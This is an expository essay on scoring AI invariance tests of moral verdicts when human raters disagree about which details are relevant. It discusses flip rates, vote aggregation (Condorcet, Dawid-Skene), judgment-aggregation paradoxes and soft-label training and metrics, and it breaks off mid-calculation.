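# Scoring AI invariance tests when people disagree about what is relevant

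## What an invariance test measures and who decides what is irrelevant

An invariance test checks whether an AI model gives the same verdict on a case when a tester changes a detail that should make no difference. Researchers run these tests on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because people now ask them for advice and decisions on questions that have no established correct answer.

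Suppose a woman on her way to work comes across an injured man on the pavement. Nobody else is near, and helping him will make her miss a meeting. A tester asks a model whether she should stop, first with the man in a blue jacket and then with him in a grey one. The original case and its altered version form a *test pair*. If the model says she should stop in one version but may walk on in the other, that change of verdict is a *flip*. The *flip rate* is the share of test pairs on which the model flips, so a model that changes its verdict on 12 of 200 pairs has a flip rate of 6%. Some of those flips may have nothing to do with the jackets, because language models can give different answers to the same words on different runs. The *noise floor* is how often the model changes its verdict when the tester repeats the identical case. If the noise floor is 5%, a flip rate of 6% is little evidence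 that jacket colour affects the verdict.

The scene adapts an example from *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well language models identify the morally important features of a situation. The paper points out that people who meet someone injured in the street notice the injury at once and disregard the day of the week, the light and the person's clothes. Apparent age is different because it may bear on how vulnerable the person is. A tester who changed the man's age from thirty to eighty would still have a pair of cases to compare, but would have to justify expecting the same verdict.

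### Testing without an answer key

An ordinary evaluation compares a model's answers with people's answers. Usually several raters judge each item and the evaluator records a single answer, most often the majority's, as the *hard label*. A *soft label* records the proportion of raters who gave each answer. If seven raters in ten say the woman must stop and three say she may walk on, the hard label is "must stop" and the soft label is 0.7 to 0.3. With either kind of label, the evaluator needs people's verdicts before judging whether the model's verdict is right or wrong.

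An invariance test does not require a correct answer for each input. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the idea into language processing from software engineering, where programmers who cannot check each output of a program check relations between outputs. One of their tests took tweets sent to airlines, swapped one place name for another (such as Cuba for Canada) and checked whether a model still rated the tweet as equally positive or negative. Five models failed between 6.4% and 20.8% of the time. The tester did not have to decide how positive any tweet was, only whether the swap was "label-preserving", the paper's term for a change that should not affect the correct rating, which is easy to judge for place names in airline tweets.

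The attraction is greater where correct verdicts are out of reach. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) takes bail as one of its cases. Nobody can find out whether a suspect would have reoffended if the court jailed him, and people may disagree about the right decision anyway, especially once fairness enters. Yet the model GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes, and one can call that a fault without any view on who deserves bail. (Here the altered detail should matter, in a known direction. An invariance test is the special case in which the expected effect is zero.)

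So the tester doesn't have to judge which verdict is right, but does have to judge what is relevant. Whether that is an improvement depends on the details of the test. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, had models divide priority for treatment between two patients. In the closest version, Person A has an 85% chance of success and Person B 82.5%, and each would gain about 20 quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by health), so the expected benefits are 17 and 16.5 years. The researchers then added one sentence of contrasting information, such as which patient is a primary caregiver, and counted a flip whenever the probability the model gave to Person B rose from 0.5 or below to above 0.5. Their instructions to the model listed treatment success rates, expected health outcomes and severity of disease as the relevant clinical factors. Caregiving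 is not on the list, but many people would think it belongs there, at least in a near-tie, since a caregiver's death leaves someone else without care. The instructions don't settle whether the model ought to consider it.

The same study shows that counting flips is a rough measure, because a move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip but a move from 0.10 to 0.45 does not. Gibson and colleagues therefore treat the average shift in probability as their main result. For 16 of 32 combinations of model and attribute, that average differed significantly depending on whether the model could see its own earlier answer.

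### Verdicts and relevance judgments

For a test pair, the verdict question is what someone in the case should do, and the relevance question is whether the changed detail should affect that verdict. A rater's answer to the relevance question is a *relevance judgment*, and the *irrelevance share*, *q*, is the share of raters who say the detail should not affect the verdict. An invariance test depends on *q*, but the data researchers already have are mostly verdicts, and they may be tempted to infer *q* from them.

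A test pair in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) shows why that fails. Every New Year the Patel family meets to divide up the care of its ageing relatives. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency. Her father says the tradition teaches the young their duties, while she thinks it pushes the same women into unpaid work. The altered version adds details that the researchers class as irrelevant, including a spoon tapping a glass in the kitchen and Anika's job as a nurse.

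Ten raters might split five to five on whether Anika should keep to the ritual, but all ten would presumably dismiss the spoon as irrelevant, so *q* would be 1. If all ten think she may hire the agency, they could still disagree about whether her nursing job is relevant. One might hold that a trained carer owes her family more of her own time, and another that a woman who nurses strangers all week has a better claim to relief, while the other eight see no connection. In that case *q* would be 0.8 despite the unanimous verdict.

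Collecting verdicts on both versions would not make the inference valid, because opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose ten raters are divided, and learning that Anika is a nurse moves two of them from "keep the ritual" to "hire the agency" and two others the opposite way. Four of the ten have treated the detail as relevant, but the soft label is unchanged.

People's verdicts can also depend on a detail that they say should not count when asked directly. The best-known data concern the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, reran a simpler version on American and British samples. One group faced a *forced choice*, meaning that they had to pick one side to save. Asked about men and women, 87.7% of that group chose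 to save the women. A second group could also answer that the car should treat both equally, and 97.9% chose that answer. From the first group's verdicts alone, one would conclude that people want sex to count.

In a follow-up, Bigman and Gray reworded the extra option so that the car would decide without considering personal features, which is very nearly the same as asking whether those features are relevant. For gender, 92.6% of respondents chose this option, but 53.1% of the same respondents wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

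In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, did not accept all of this criticism. They observed that the word "kill" appeared in the two unequal options but not in the equal one. With the follow-up's more neutral wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also had data from 585,531 users who had set sliders to show how much each feature should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equal treatment was the most common position for gender but not for age, where users still clearly favoured the young. On social status, users' choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of high standing, while their sliders favoured equal treatment. The gap between verdicts and relevance judgments therefore remains for some features despite the objection, though its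 size depends a good deal on the wording.

Work on plainer tasks also suggests that people can agree on an answer without agreeing on what supports it. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, studied annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning and measured how much these overlapped between annotators, on a scale where 1 is identical. In one of their two datasets, the overlap averaged 0.62 when four annotators gave the same label and 0.54 when they gave three different labels, so agreement on the answer was a weak guide to agreement on the reasons. The gap was wider in the other dataset, 0.76 against 0.50. Labels therefore carry some information about reasons, but not enough to reconstruct them.

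### How recent tests settle irrelevance

If *q* has to come from somewhere other than verdicts, one would expect test designers to collect it. Two studies from 2026 show what designers do in practice. They share some materials but reach nearly opposite conclusions about how robust models are.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) builds on experiments in which pleasant smells or lawnmower noise appeared to change how helpful people were. The researchers chose ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative short first-person stories from a psychological database, where readers had rated how pleasant or unpleasant each one was. They also used 30 images, which had similar but mostly weaker effects. The researchers read the stories and judged for themselves which were morally irrelevant. They excluded stories with a moral lesson and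 stories of extreme events such as a death in the family, reasoning that grief might excuse a person from ordinary duties. The remaining stories described mild events, such as a picnic, an evening spent brushing out a stiff hairdo, or a drunk grabbing the narrator's sleeve at a railway station.

Each story went in front of a moral scenario, joined to it by the word "Later". In the main experiment the model then chose between two actions, and the researchers calculated how much probability it gave to the action that follows a common moral rule:

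*p*(follows the rule) / [*p*(follows the rule) + *p*(breaks the rule)]

In scenarios with a clearly preferable action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, Llama-3.2-3B gave that action an average probability of 96.2% with no story and 66.5% after a negative one. Qwen3-4B fell from 98.0% to 86.1%, and GPT-4.1, by far the strongest of the four models, fell from 99.8% to 98.8%. The headline shift of about 30 points therefore comes from one small model, and mood does not explain all of it, because neutral stories alone brought Llama down to 75.7%. Since these are average probabilities and not flip rates, a fall to 66.5% could mean that the model reversed its choice in a third of the scenarios, or that it became less sure in all of them and reversed none. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but did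 not remove it.

Kilov and colleagues built a much larger test, MORPH-1K, with 1,000 short moral cases written by GPT-5.4, partly because they distrusted the alternatives. Human comparison is slow and expensive, and they cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses in online surveys may be fraudulent or otherwise compromised. Using one language model to grade another's moral sensitivity assumes that the grader is already morally sensitive. They argue that testing for invariance avoids both problems because it requires no judgment about the quality of a response.

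MORPH-1K requires a judgment about what counts as noise. It uses several kinds: the distractor stories from Shaw and colleagues, unrelated chat histories, and extra details that GPT-5.4 wrote into the cases. For the extra details, the researchers automatically checked each edit with a dictionary that scores words for moral content, and accepted it only if it lowered the ratio of moral to non-moral words. They then had GPT-5.4 add features that might matter morally in other circumstances but supposedly not in the case at hand. Finally, two experts independently reviewed a sample, and after 30 cases they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

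The dictionary check is weaker than it looks because it detects moral words like "betrayal", whereas a detail's relevance depends on the case. "Who works as a nurse" can be relevant without containing any moral vocabulary. The expert review is better evidence. If each of the two experts independently had a one-in-five chance of calling any given addition relevant, they would have agreed on irrelevance only about 64% of the time, so their near-total agreement over 30 cases suggests a high *q* among experts like these. It is little evidence of how nurses, or daughters in families like the Patels, would judge the same additions.

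MORPH-1K's results were reassuring. Eight models, all released between February and April 2026, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise. The researchers converted the features into numerical vectors that represent meaning and measured how closely the two lists matched, on a scale where 1 is identical. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.61, and every model scored at least about 0.16 above its own baseline for unrelated cases. The number of features changed significantly in 34 of 40 combinations of model and type of noise. Kilov and colleagues interpret this as a change in format rather than moral content, but acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to tell.

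Why such different pictures, when some of the stories are the same? The models differ, for a start. Three of the four in the distractor study are small, and in the main experiment they had to answer with a single letter, whereas MORPH-1K ran larger models with reasoning set to high. The yardsticks differ too. Shaw and colleagues look for any reliable departure from the answer without a story, and MORPH-1K asks for more resemblance than two unrelated cases would show, which is a low bar. (It is also not a noise floor, which would come from comparing two sets of answers to the same unaltered case.)

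More important, models taking MORPH-1K never give a verdict. They answer something close to the relevance question, and a model could name the same considerations every time and still decide differently. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, give some reason to think this happens. They placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs, including monitoring a chemical plant with a developing leak, and reworded each situation five ways. By their own judgment, the rewording changed no morally relevant feature and no number. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, rewording alone changed how often it took the measured action by 97 percentage points. The worst-case change was 86 points for GLM 5.1 and 55 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. All three had passed MORPH-1K. These results come from dilemmas built so that either choice is defensible, where verdicts are likely to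 be least stable, but they make it hard to treat stable lists of features as evidence of stable decisions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, studying moral verdicts on Reddit posts, also found that some flipped when only the narrator's point of view changed.

The two prompts also differ in how they connect the story to the dilemma. Shaw and colleagues' prompt runs from the story straight into the dilemma and then asks what "you" would do, so the drunk at the station is part of the day of the person who must choose. In MORPH-1K the story comes first and the prompt then asks about "the following story", so the drunk is not part of the case. Someone who thinks that being badly shaken is a small excuse for not helping a stranger could call the episode relevant in the first arrangement and irrelevant in the second. Qwen3-4B gave similar reasoning in the distractor study, suggesting that an unpleasant experience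 with a roommate might have left the person in a bad mood and so affected the choice. People could disagree about whether that is a failure to ignore noise or a fair reading of the prompt. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their limitations, where they call moral irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual".

None of these studies estimated *q* for its pairs from a broad group of raters, although other researchers have asked crowd workers the relevance question for pairs of online comments. The omission is harmless for a jacket or a tapping spoon. But six raters in ten could easily say that Anika's job, a patient's dependants or an injured man's age should not count, while four say that it should. The usual remedy is to take the majority's answer as the hard label, call the detail irrelevant and count a full error if the model flips. But a model that flips on such a pair has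 done what four people in ten would allow. How should a tester score that flip?

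## The case for one label per test pair

Counting that flip as a full error has advantages beyond convenience, although it looks crude because the four raters who disagreed have no effect on the model's score.

Somebody has to act on a test's result. A hospital choosing a triage model, for example, wants to know whether the model passed, and the result is little help if the tester cannot say what counts as passing.

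Equal treatment also does not seem to come in degrees. Suppose 70% of people endorse a rule that landlords must not let race affect who gets a flat. The 70% may be evidence about whether the rule is right, or whether it covers some borderline case, but once the rule applies, a landlord has either kept it or broken it. Similarly, a defendant who loses in court by two judges to one owes the same damages as one who loses by three to none.

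Raters also misread cases, get tired and click the wrong button. With one rater per pair, every such mistake goes into the answer key. A vote among several raters removes most of them, and the mathematics for calculating how many is more than two centuries old.

### How a vote removes errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved what is now called the jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority of an odd-sized group then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

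Take raters who are each right 70% of the time. Three of them produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The same calculation for nine raters gives 90.1%, so the majority vote of nine mediocre raters is fairly accurate. The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is wrong more often than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and the majority of nine 26.7%.

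Independence is the harder condition to meet, because it can fail even when raters never speak to each other. Shared evidence, a shared language or an overheated room can push several of them into the same error. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on the three quarters of test pairs that are easy, and 40% of the time on the remaining quarter, which are misleading. The average rater is still right 70% of the time. But a majority vote of nine raters is right 80.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% if their errors were independent. An unlimited crowd would reach only 75%, because it would be right about every easy pair and wrong about every misleading one.

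Shared prejudice is a special case. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* that majority vote converges on the truth very quickly if enough good raters outweigh the bad ones, but that in small crowds it can amplify a bias the raters share. For example, if nine raters vote independently, and each flags 55% of comments about one group and 45% of equally mild comments about another, the majority flags about 62% and 38%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 24.

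A tester who knew which raters were reliable could do better than a plain majority. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, reports the general finding that the best rule gives each voter a weight that depends on competence, with a negative weight for anyone who does worse than chance. But competence is hard to measure without an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) solved this problem for medical records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and nobody knows the patient's "true" response.

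Their method estimates the answers and the raters' error rates together. For relevance judgments, it might start with the majority's label for each pair. From those labels, it estimates how often each rater says "irrelevant" when the detail is irrelevant and when it is relevant. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the rates and probabilities stop changing.

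Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a small example in which the result overturns a vote. Their two categories are abstract, but one can read them as "relevant" and "irrelevant". Suppose 20% of details are relevant. The first rater says "relevant" for 75% of the relevant details and for 40% of the irrelevant ones, the second for 65% and 30%, and the third for 90% and 20%. On one pair the first two say "relevant" and the third says "irrelevant". To compare the two possible truths, multiply how common each is by the probability that it would produce those three answers:

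relevant: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

irrelevant: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The detail is therefore irrelevant with probability 0.0768 / (0.0768 + 0.00975), or 0.89, although two of the three raters called it relevant. The probability is this high partly because most details are irrelevant, but it would still be 0.66 if relevant and irrelevant details were equally common, because the third rater so rarely misses a relevant detail. A careless rater who answers "irrelevant" nine times in ten, whatever the detail, has no influence on the result, because their answer multiplies the figures for "relevant" and "irrelevant" by the same factor.

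The method is still in use. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and video, uses it to merge annotators' votes. In simulations for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), with three to seven votes per item, the method recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points when no simulated annotator was adversarial.

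### What the arithmetic assumes

A supermarket product does have a correct category, and the simulation built one in. Condorcet's theorem and Dawid and Skene's model also assume that a correct answer exists. Condorcet's own version assumes that raters err independently, while Dawid and Skene's model assumes that they do so given the correct answer. How much confidence agreement deserves depends on this independence. Suppose both answers start out equally likely, and three raters who are each right 80% of the time all say "irrelevant". If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If all three are repeating the same thing they learned at school, the odds are 4 to 1.

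The first assumption matters more here. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) applies the model to two datasets in which dozens of people rated each item safe or unsafe, and where their disagreement may not be error. The model assigned a label with over 99% confidence to 92% of items in one dataset and 98% in the other. It reached this near-certainty by treating the people who said "safe" as unreliable raters. It estimated that raters recognise a truly unsafe item about 80% of the time but a truly safe one only 50% to 61% of the time, which is little better than chance.

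Kohli concedes that this does not prove the model wrong. If safety has a single correct answer, the confident labels might be closer to it than the raw proportions. But the result does show that the model's output cannot reveal that this assumption is false, because the model cannot represent two competent raters who understand a case and still disagree.

A defender of aggregation needs there to be a correct answer about relevance, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems do not require moral facts that hold independently of human societies. The answer can depend on a norm that a society has constructed, provided the norm exists before the vote. A hospital's published triage rules would qualify, as would the norm against racial discrimination in many places. The wording of the question also matters. Dietrich and Spiekermann contrast asking British voters whether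 they "prefer" to stay in the European Union, which elicits a preference, with asking whether membership is "better for the UK", which at least looks like a question with a right answer.

A defender of single labels could also argue that majority vote is a fair procedure, without claiming that it finds the true label. Between two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one extra vote break a tie. That is a reasonable argument for using it when a group must make a decision, but it is no reason to call the minority mistaken. One could also question whether the rule should treat both options alike when one of them is equal treatment.

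### Comments that deserve the same treatment

For details such as race or religion, an invariance test applies the principle of individual fairness, which says that similar individuals should be treated similarly. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, trace it to Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who in 2012 expected experts to supply a similarity metric, a number for how alike any two people are for a given task. Hardly anyone has managed to produce one. A recruiter may know that a machine learning researcher with many citations is about as strong as a programming languages researcher with fewer, because the two fields cite differently, but be unable to express this as a formula. Lahoti and colleagues therefore ask the easier question of whether two people deserve the same treatment. They regard the answers as subjective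 and noisy, and suggest aggregating over many people to reduce the problem.

The claim that equal treatment has no degrees needs a qualification. In the original proposal, similarity had degrees, and the yes-or-no question replaced those degrees largely because people can answer it.

The closest precedent for collecting relevance judgments on test pairs comes from content moderation. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) wanted a toxicity classifier, which decides whether an online comment is abusive, to treat comments alike when they differ only in the group they mention. To alter some comments from a public collection of about two million, they swapped words from fixed lists, trained a model to mask the words that marked one group and fill in words for another, and asked the language model GPT-3 to rewrite comments.

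Some altered comments make unfair tests. Word swaps turned the "white house" into the "black house". A comment that teased "you boys" about fishing on their vacations became a comment about "you Hindus", which many people read as mockery. Dorner and colleagues therefore showed 720 pairs, 240 from each method, to nine crowd workers each. The changes were between male and female, Christian and Muslim, and black and white. The workers judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. They could answer that both should be treated the same, that deleting one particular comment would be easier to justify, or that it would be fine to delete either one and keep the other. The first answer is close to a judgment that the change is irrelevant, so the share of the nine workers who chose it is an estimate of *q*.

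| How the pair was made | Answers that called different treatment unfair | Pairs with that answer after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Trained rewriting model | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |

For word replacement, the vote raises the "treat alike" share from 85.9% of answers to 97.5% of pairs. Nine workers judged 240 pairs, giving 2,160 answers, of which about 305 dissented from "treat alike". Only six pairs did not receive that label after the vote, and they could account for at most 54 of the dissenting answers. At least 250 or so therefore fell on the 234 pairs that did receive it, an average of slightly more than one dissenter per pair.

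Some of the dissent was probably sincere, because the study had already filtered out much of the carelessness. After pilot experiments attracted bots and people who had misunderstood the task, Dorner and colleagues admitted only workers who answered at least nine of ten obvious pairs correctly, included an attention check in each batch, and asked for a written explanation of one answer. Someone who favors aggregating answers by vote would treat the dissenting answers, about one in nine, as mistakes that the other workers corrected, but the vote produces the same 97.5% whether those answers were mistakes or sincere disagreement.

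### Doubtful pairs

The next stage is even harder to interpret. Dorner and colleagues had about 100,000 candidate pairs, too many for people to judge, so they trained a second classifier to predict which pairs deserve the same treatment. It learned from 5,490 pairs with one human answer each, most of them chosen because the classifier was unsure about them. Because it leaned towards "treat alike", the researchers collected two more answers for each of 500 doubtful pairs that both the human and the classifier had labelled that way. For 47% of these pairs, the majority of the three answers was "treat differently".

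Since the first answer was always "treat alike", a label could switch only if both new workers contradicted it. The 47% switch rate is a strong argument against trusting a single rater on a doubtful pair, but a weaker one for trusting three, because two very different situations would produce it. In one, the first worker made a mistake on 47% of the pairs, and everyone else favours different treatment on those pairs. In the other, 68.6% of people favour different treatment on every one of the 500 pairs, and both new workers come from that group 47% of the time (0.686² ≈ 0.47). The switched labels don't show whether the first worker made mistakes or people disagree about the pairs.

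At this stage the workers were no longer giving their own opinion. The question was whether "the average American" would consider different treatment unfair. This suits the aggregator well, because it is a question about public opinion and has a factual answer for a vote to track. It also changes what the label means: a worker who thinks the average American is wrong should still report the average American's view. (In the earlier study, which asked for both, the totals were nearly identical.)

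For the final evaluation, five workers judged each of 500 randomly chosen pairs. They answered "treat alike" 70.9% of the time, and the vote gave that label to 394 pairs (78.8%). Dorner and colleagues defined a toxicity classifier's fairness as the share of these 394 pairs on which it gives both comments the same verdict, so fairness is one minus the flip rate. An ordinary classifier scored 82.1%, a flip rate of 17.9%. Training it to give similar outputs on all the generated pairs raised fairness to 96.5%, and training it only on the pairs that the second classifier approved raised fairness to 97.4%. The difference between the two methods is too small to count as a clear improvement. Both lowered balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments, from 88.2% to 85.9%.

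The approval step may have added little because the second classifier was not very good. At its standard setting, it agreed with the workers' majority on 81.1% of pairs, while always answering "treat alike" would have agreed on 78.8%. People's judgments therefore mattered mostly in the scoring, where they determined which pairs counted. A pair counted in full if three of the five workers favored equal treatment, and not at all if only two did.

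Dorner and colleagues were more cautious about majority-vote labels than many who have used them since. They warn against using their labels directly to judge fairness in high-stakes applications, citing "substantial disagreement" among participants. The participants were also all in the United States and were neither direct stakeholders nor experts in discrimination law. Dorner and colleagues call majority vote a natural choice but name three alternatives. Jury learning and multi-annotator models keep information about how different raters answer. The third alternative would require equal treatment whenever at least one participant believes it is required.

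That last rule has some appeal when discrimination is at stake, because it favors the person who might be discriminated against. But the result depends heavily on how many people the tester asks. If only 20% of the population thinks a pair deserves equal treatment, a panel of three will include at least one such person 49% of the time, and a panel of nine will include one 87% of the time. With a large enough panel, the rule would label almost every detail irrelevant.

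### When majorities contradict each other

Even careful raters with consistent views can together produce an inconsistent answer key. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) starts from a problem that legal scholars had noticed in courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. Two judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. The defendant is cleared if the judges vote directly on liability, but found liable if they vote separately on the contract and the breach.

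The same thing can happen with relevance. Imagine a model that advises on bail, and a test pair that changes only the suspect's income. Three raters consider three claims:

| | Income stands in for race here | Stand-ins for race must not matter | Income must not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Rater 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

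Rater 1 thinks income is a stand-in for race but sees nothing wrong with using it. Rater 2 objects to using stand-ins for race but doubts that income is one in this case. Rater 3 thinks income is a stand-in and objects to using stand-ins, so concludes that income must not matter. Each rater is consistent, but a different majority supports each of three incompatible claims, which are that income is a stand-in for race, that such stand-ins must not matter, and that income may matter.

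A tester who asks only about income will therefore label it relevant and excuse a flip, while a tester who asks about the two grounds and infers income's relevance from the answers will label it irrelevant and count the same flip as an error. Worse, a model that reasoned correctly from the majority's premises would fail a test built from the majority's conclusions. List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting, since no procedure that satisfies a few undemanding conditions can guarantee consistent collective judgments from every combination of consistent individual ones.

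A defender of single labels can reply that an invariance test needs a label only for the changed detail, so the tester can ask raters whether income is relevant without asking why. This works for one pair, but a benchmark with hundreds of pairs will also vary postcodes, surnames and schools, and the separate votes on these details may fit no principle that any rater holds.

A better reply is to stop voting on matters of fact. The tester can look up whether income stands in for race among these suspects, because that is a statistical question. If it does, Rater 2 no longer has a reason to let income matter, and the vote on income becomes two to one for "must not matter", in line with the majority on stand-ins. If it does not, Rater 3 no longer has a reason to object to income, and the majority's "no" stands without contradiction. The raters then disagree only about the norm.

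The contradiction also does not arise in every group. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that majority vote stays consistent if the raters can be lined up so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. The three raters above cannot form such a line, because each is alone on one of the claims and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. Raters who differ mainly in how strict they are about discrimination might well form one, but a tester would have to check.

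These replies suggest a more defensible version of the one-label practice. The tester would settle the facts first, ask several screened raters a single question about the norm, and keep only pairs on which nearly all of them agree. A bare majority is less reliable, because a panel of three drawn from a population that splits six to four returns the minority's answer about 35% of the time. The stricter test has a clear pass condition, and a flip on one of its pairs is hard to justify. It would keep the pairs about the jacket and the tapping spoon, but would probably have to leave out those about Anika's job, the patient's dependants and the injured man's age, so it would not measure how a model handles them.

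## The case for scoring against the distribution of judgments

This stricter test leaves out the pairs that people disagree about, and many researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle text, think the disagreement is worth recording. If ten raters are unanimous about one case and split six to four on another, the hard labels don't show that four of the raters agree with a model that misses the second case, while none agree with a model that misses the first.

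The argument goes back at least to 2015, when Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* questioned whether each item that crowd workers label has a single true answer. In 2019 Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied natural language inference, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreements persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context raters saw. A 2021 survey by Alexandra Uma and colleagues compared methods for training and testing models on data with such disagreements. But Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that most of the survey's six datasets concerned fairly objective tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, and that it explicitly excluded subjectivity. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, gave the phenomenon the name that most researchers now use, and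 argued that evaluation has to go beyond accuracy against a single label for each item.

Much of the field has now accepted the main point of these papers. Xu and Jurgens review more than 110 works and describe a shift from estimating one hidden truth, as Dawid and Skene did, towards predicting how people's answers will be distributed. The open questions are how to train a model on a distribution, how to score it, and whether either makes the model better at anything else.

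### Training on proportions

Suppose that stopping for the injured man would cost the woman a job interview, and that 60 of 100 raters say she must stop anyway. Ordinary training would record "must stop" and discard the rest. Soft-label training has four steps:

1. Turn the votes into proportions, 0.6 for "must stop" and 0.4 for "may walk on".
2. Have the model read the case and output a probability for each answer, say 0.8 and 0.2.
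3. Compute a loss, a number that is larger the worse the output fits the proportions.
4. Adjust the model's internal parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeat over many cases.

The usual loss is cross-entropy. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), a study of subjective tasks such as hate speech detection, sets its hard and soft versions side by side. Write *h* for the share of raters who gave an answer and *m* for the model's probability for that answer:

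hard loss = −ln *m*(majority's answer)

soft loss = −Σ *h* ln *m*, summed over the possible answers

The hard loss keeps falling as the model's probability for "must stop" rises towards 1. The soft loss is lowest at exactly 0.6, so training pushes a model that says 0.8 back down. (Showing the model each of the 100 votes as a separate example has the same effect, because the average loss is identical.)

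Some of the early evidence came from a 2019 study in which Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected more than 500,000 judgments of 10,000 small photographs, about 50 for each, and trained classifiers on the proportion of people who chose each label. These classifiers did better on unfamiliar sets of images than classifiers trained on a single label per photograph, and were harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures.

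Collecting many new votes also corrects old labelling mistakes, so an improvement might come from those corrections rather than from keeping the proportions. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects. Replacing the original labels with the majority of the new votes improved accuracy by 1% to 4%, and training on the proportions added roughly another 4% to 6%. The benefit was larger on a set of ambiguous images than on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits whose labels were already reliable.

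On text, the advantage of soft training can disappear. In *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) trained models to spot arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. They used 1,482 tweets about vaccines and immigration, each labeled by five annotators, who disagreed on 37% of the tweets. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Against majority labels, soft training scored 0.671 and hard training 0.627. Most of that gap came from the cutoff between yes and no. Tuning the cutoff raised the hard-trained model's score to 0.662, and in cross-validation the two methods were indistinguishable at every training set size.

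Soft training also taught the model little about where people disagree. The model's average probability was between 0.5 and 0.62 whether tweets had two votes out of five or all five. A different model, which separately predicts a leaning and its confidence in that leaning, did no better on majority labels (0.675) but reproduced the exact vote split on 23.8% of tweets, up from 14.6%. The split was therefore partly learnable, which neither soft labels nor an F1 score had shown.

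In the broadest recent comparison, researchers at the University of Melbourne and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, tried fourteen training methods on six datasets. Training on separate votes or on soft labels usually beat the more elaborate methods, according to MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026). Together, these results make soft labels a sensible default when votes are available, but they are weaker evidence that a model trained this way will match the majority more often.

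### Five measures on one case

Scoring a model against a distribution requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and researchers use several. In the same case, the human split is 0.6 to 0.4 and the model's is 0.8 to 0.2.

**Cross-entropy** can serve as a score as well as a loss:

−(0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2) = 0.778

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** compares both distributions with their average, *a*, which here is 0.7 to 0.3:

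½ Σ *h* ln(*h*/*a*) + ½ Σ *m* ln(*m*/*a*) = ½ (0.0226 + 0.0257) = 0.024

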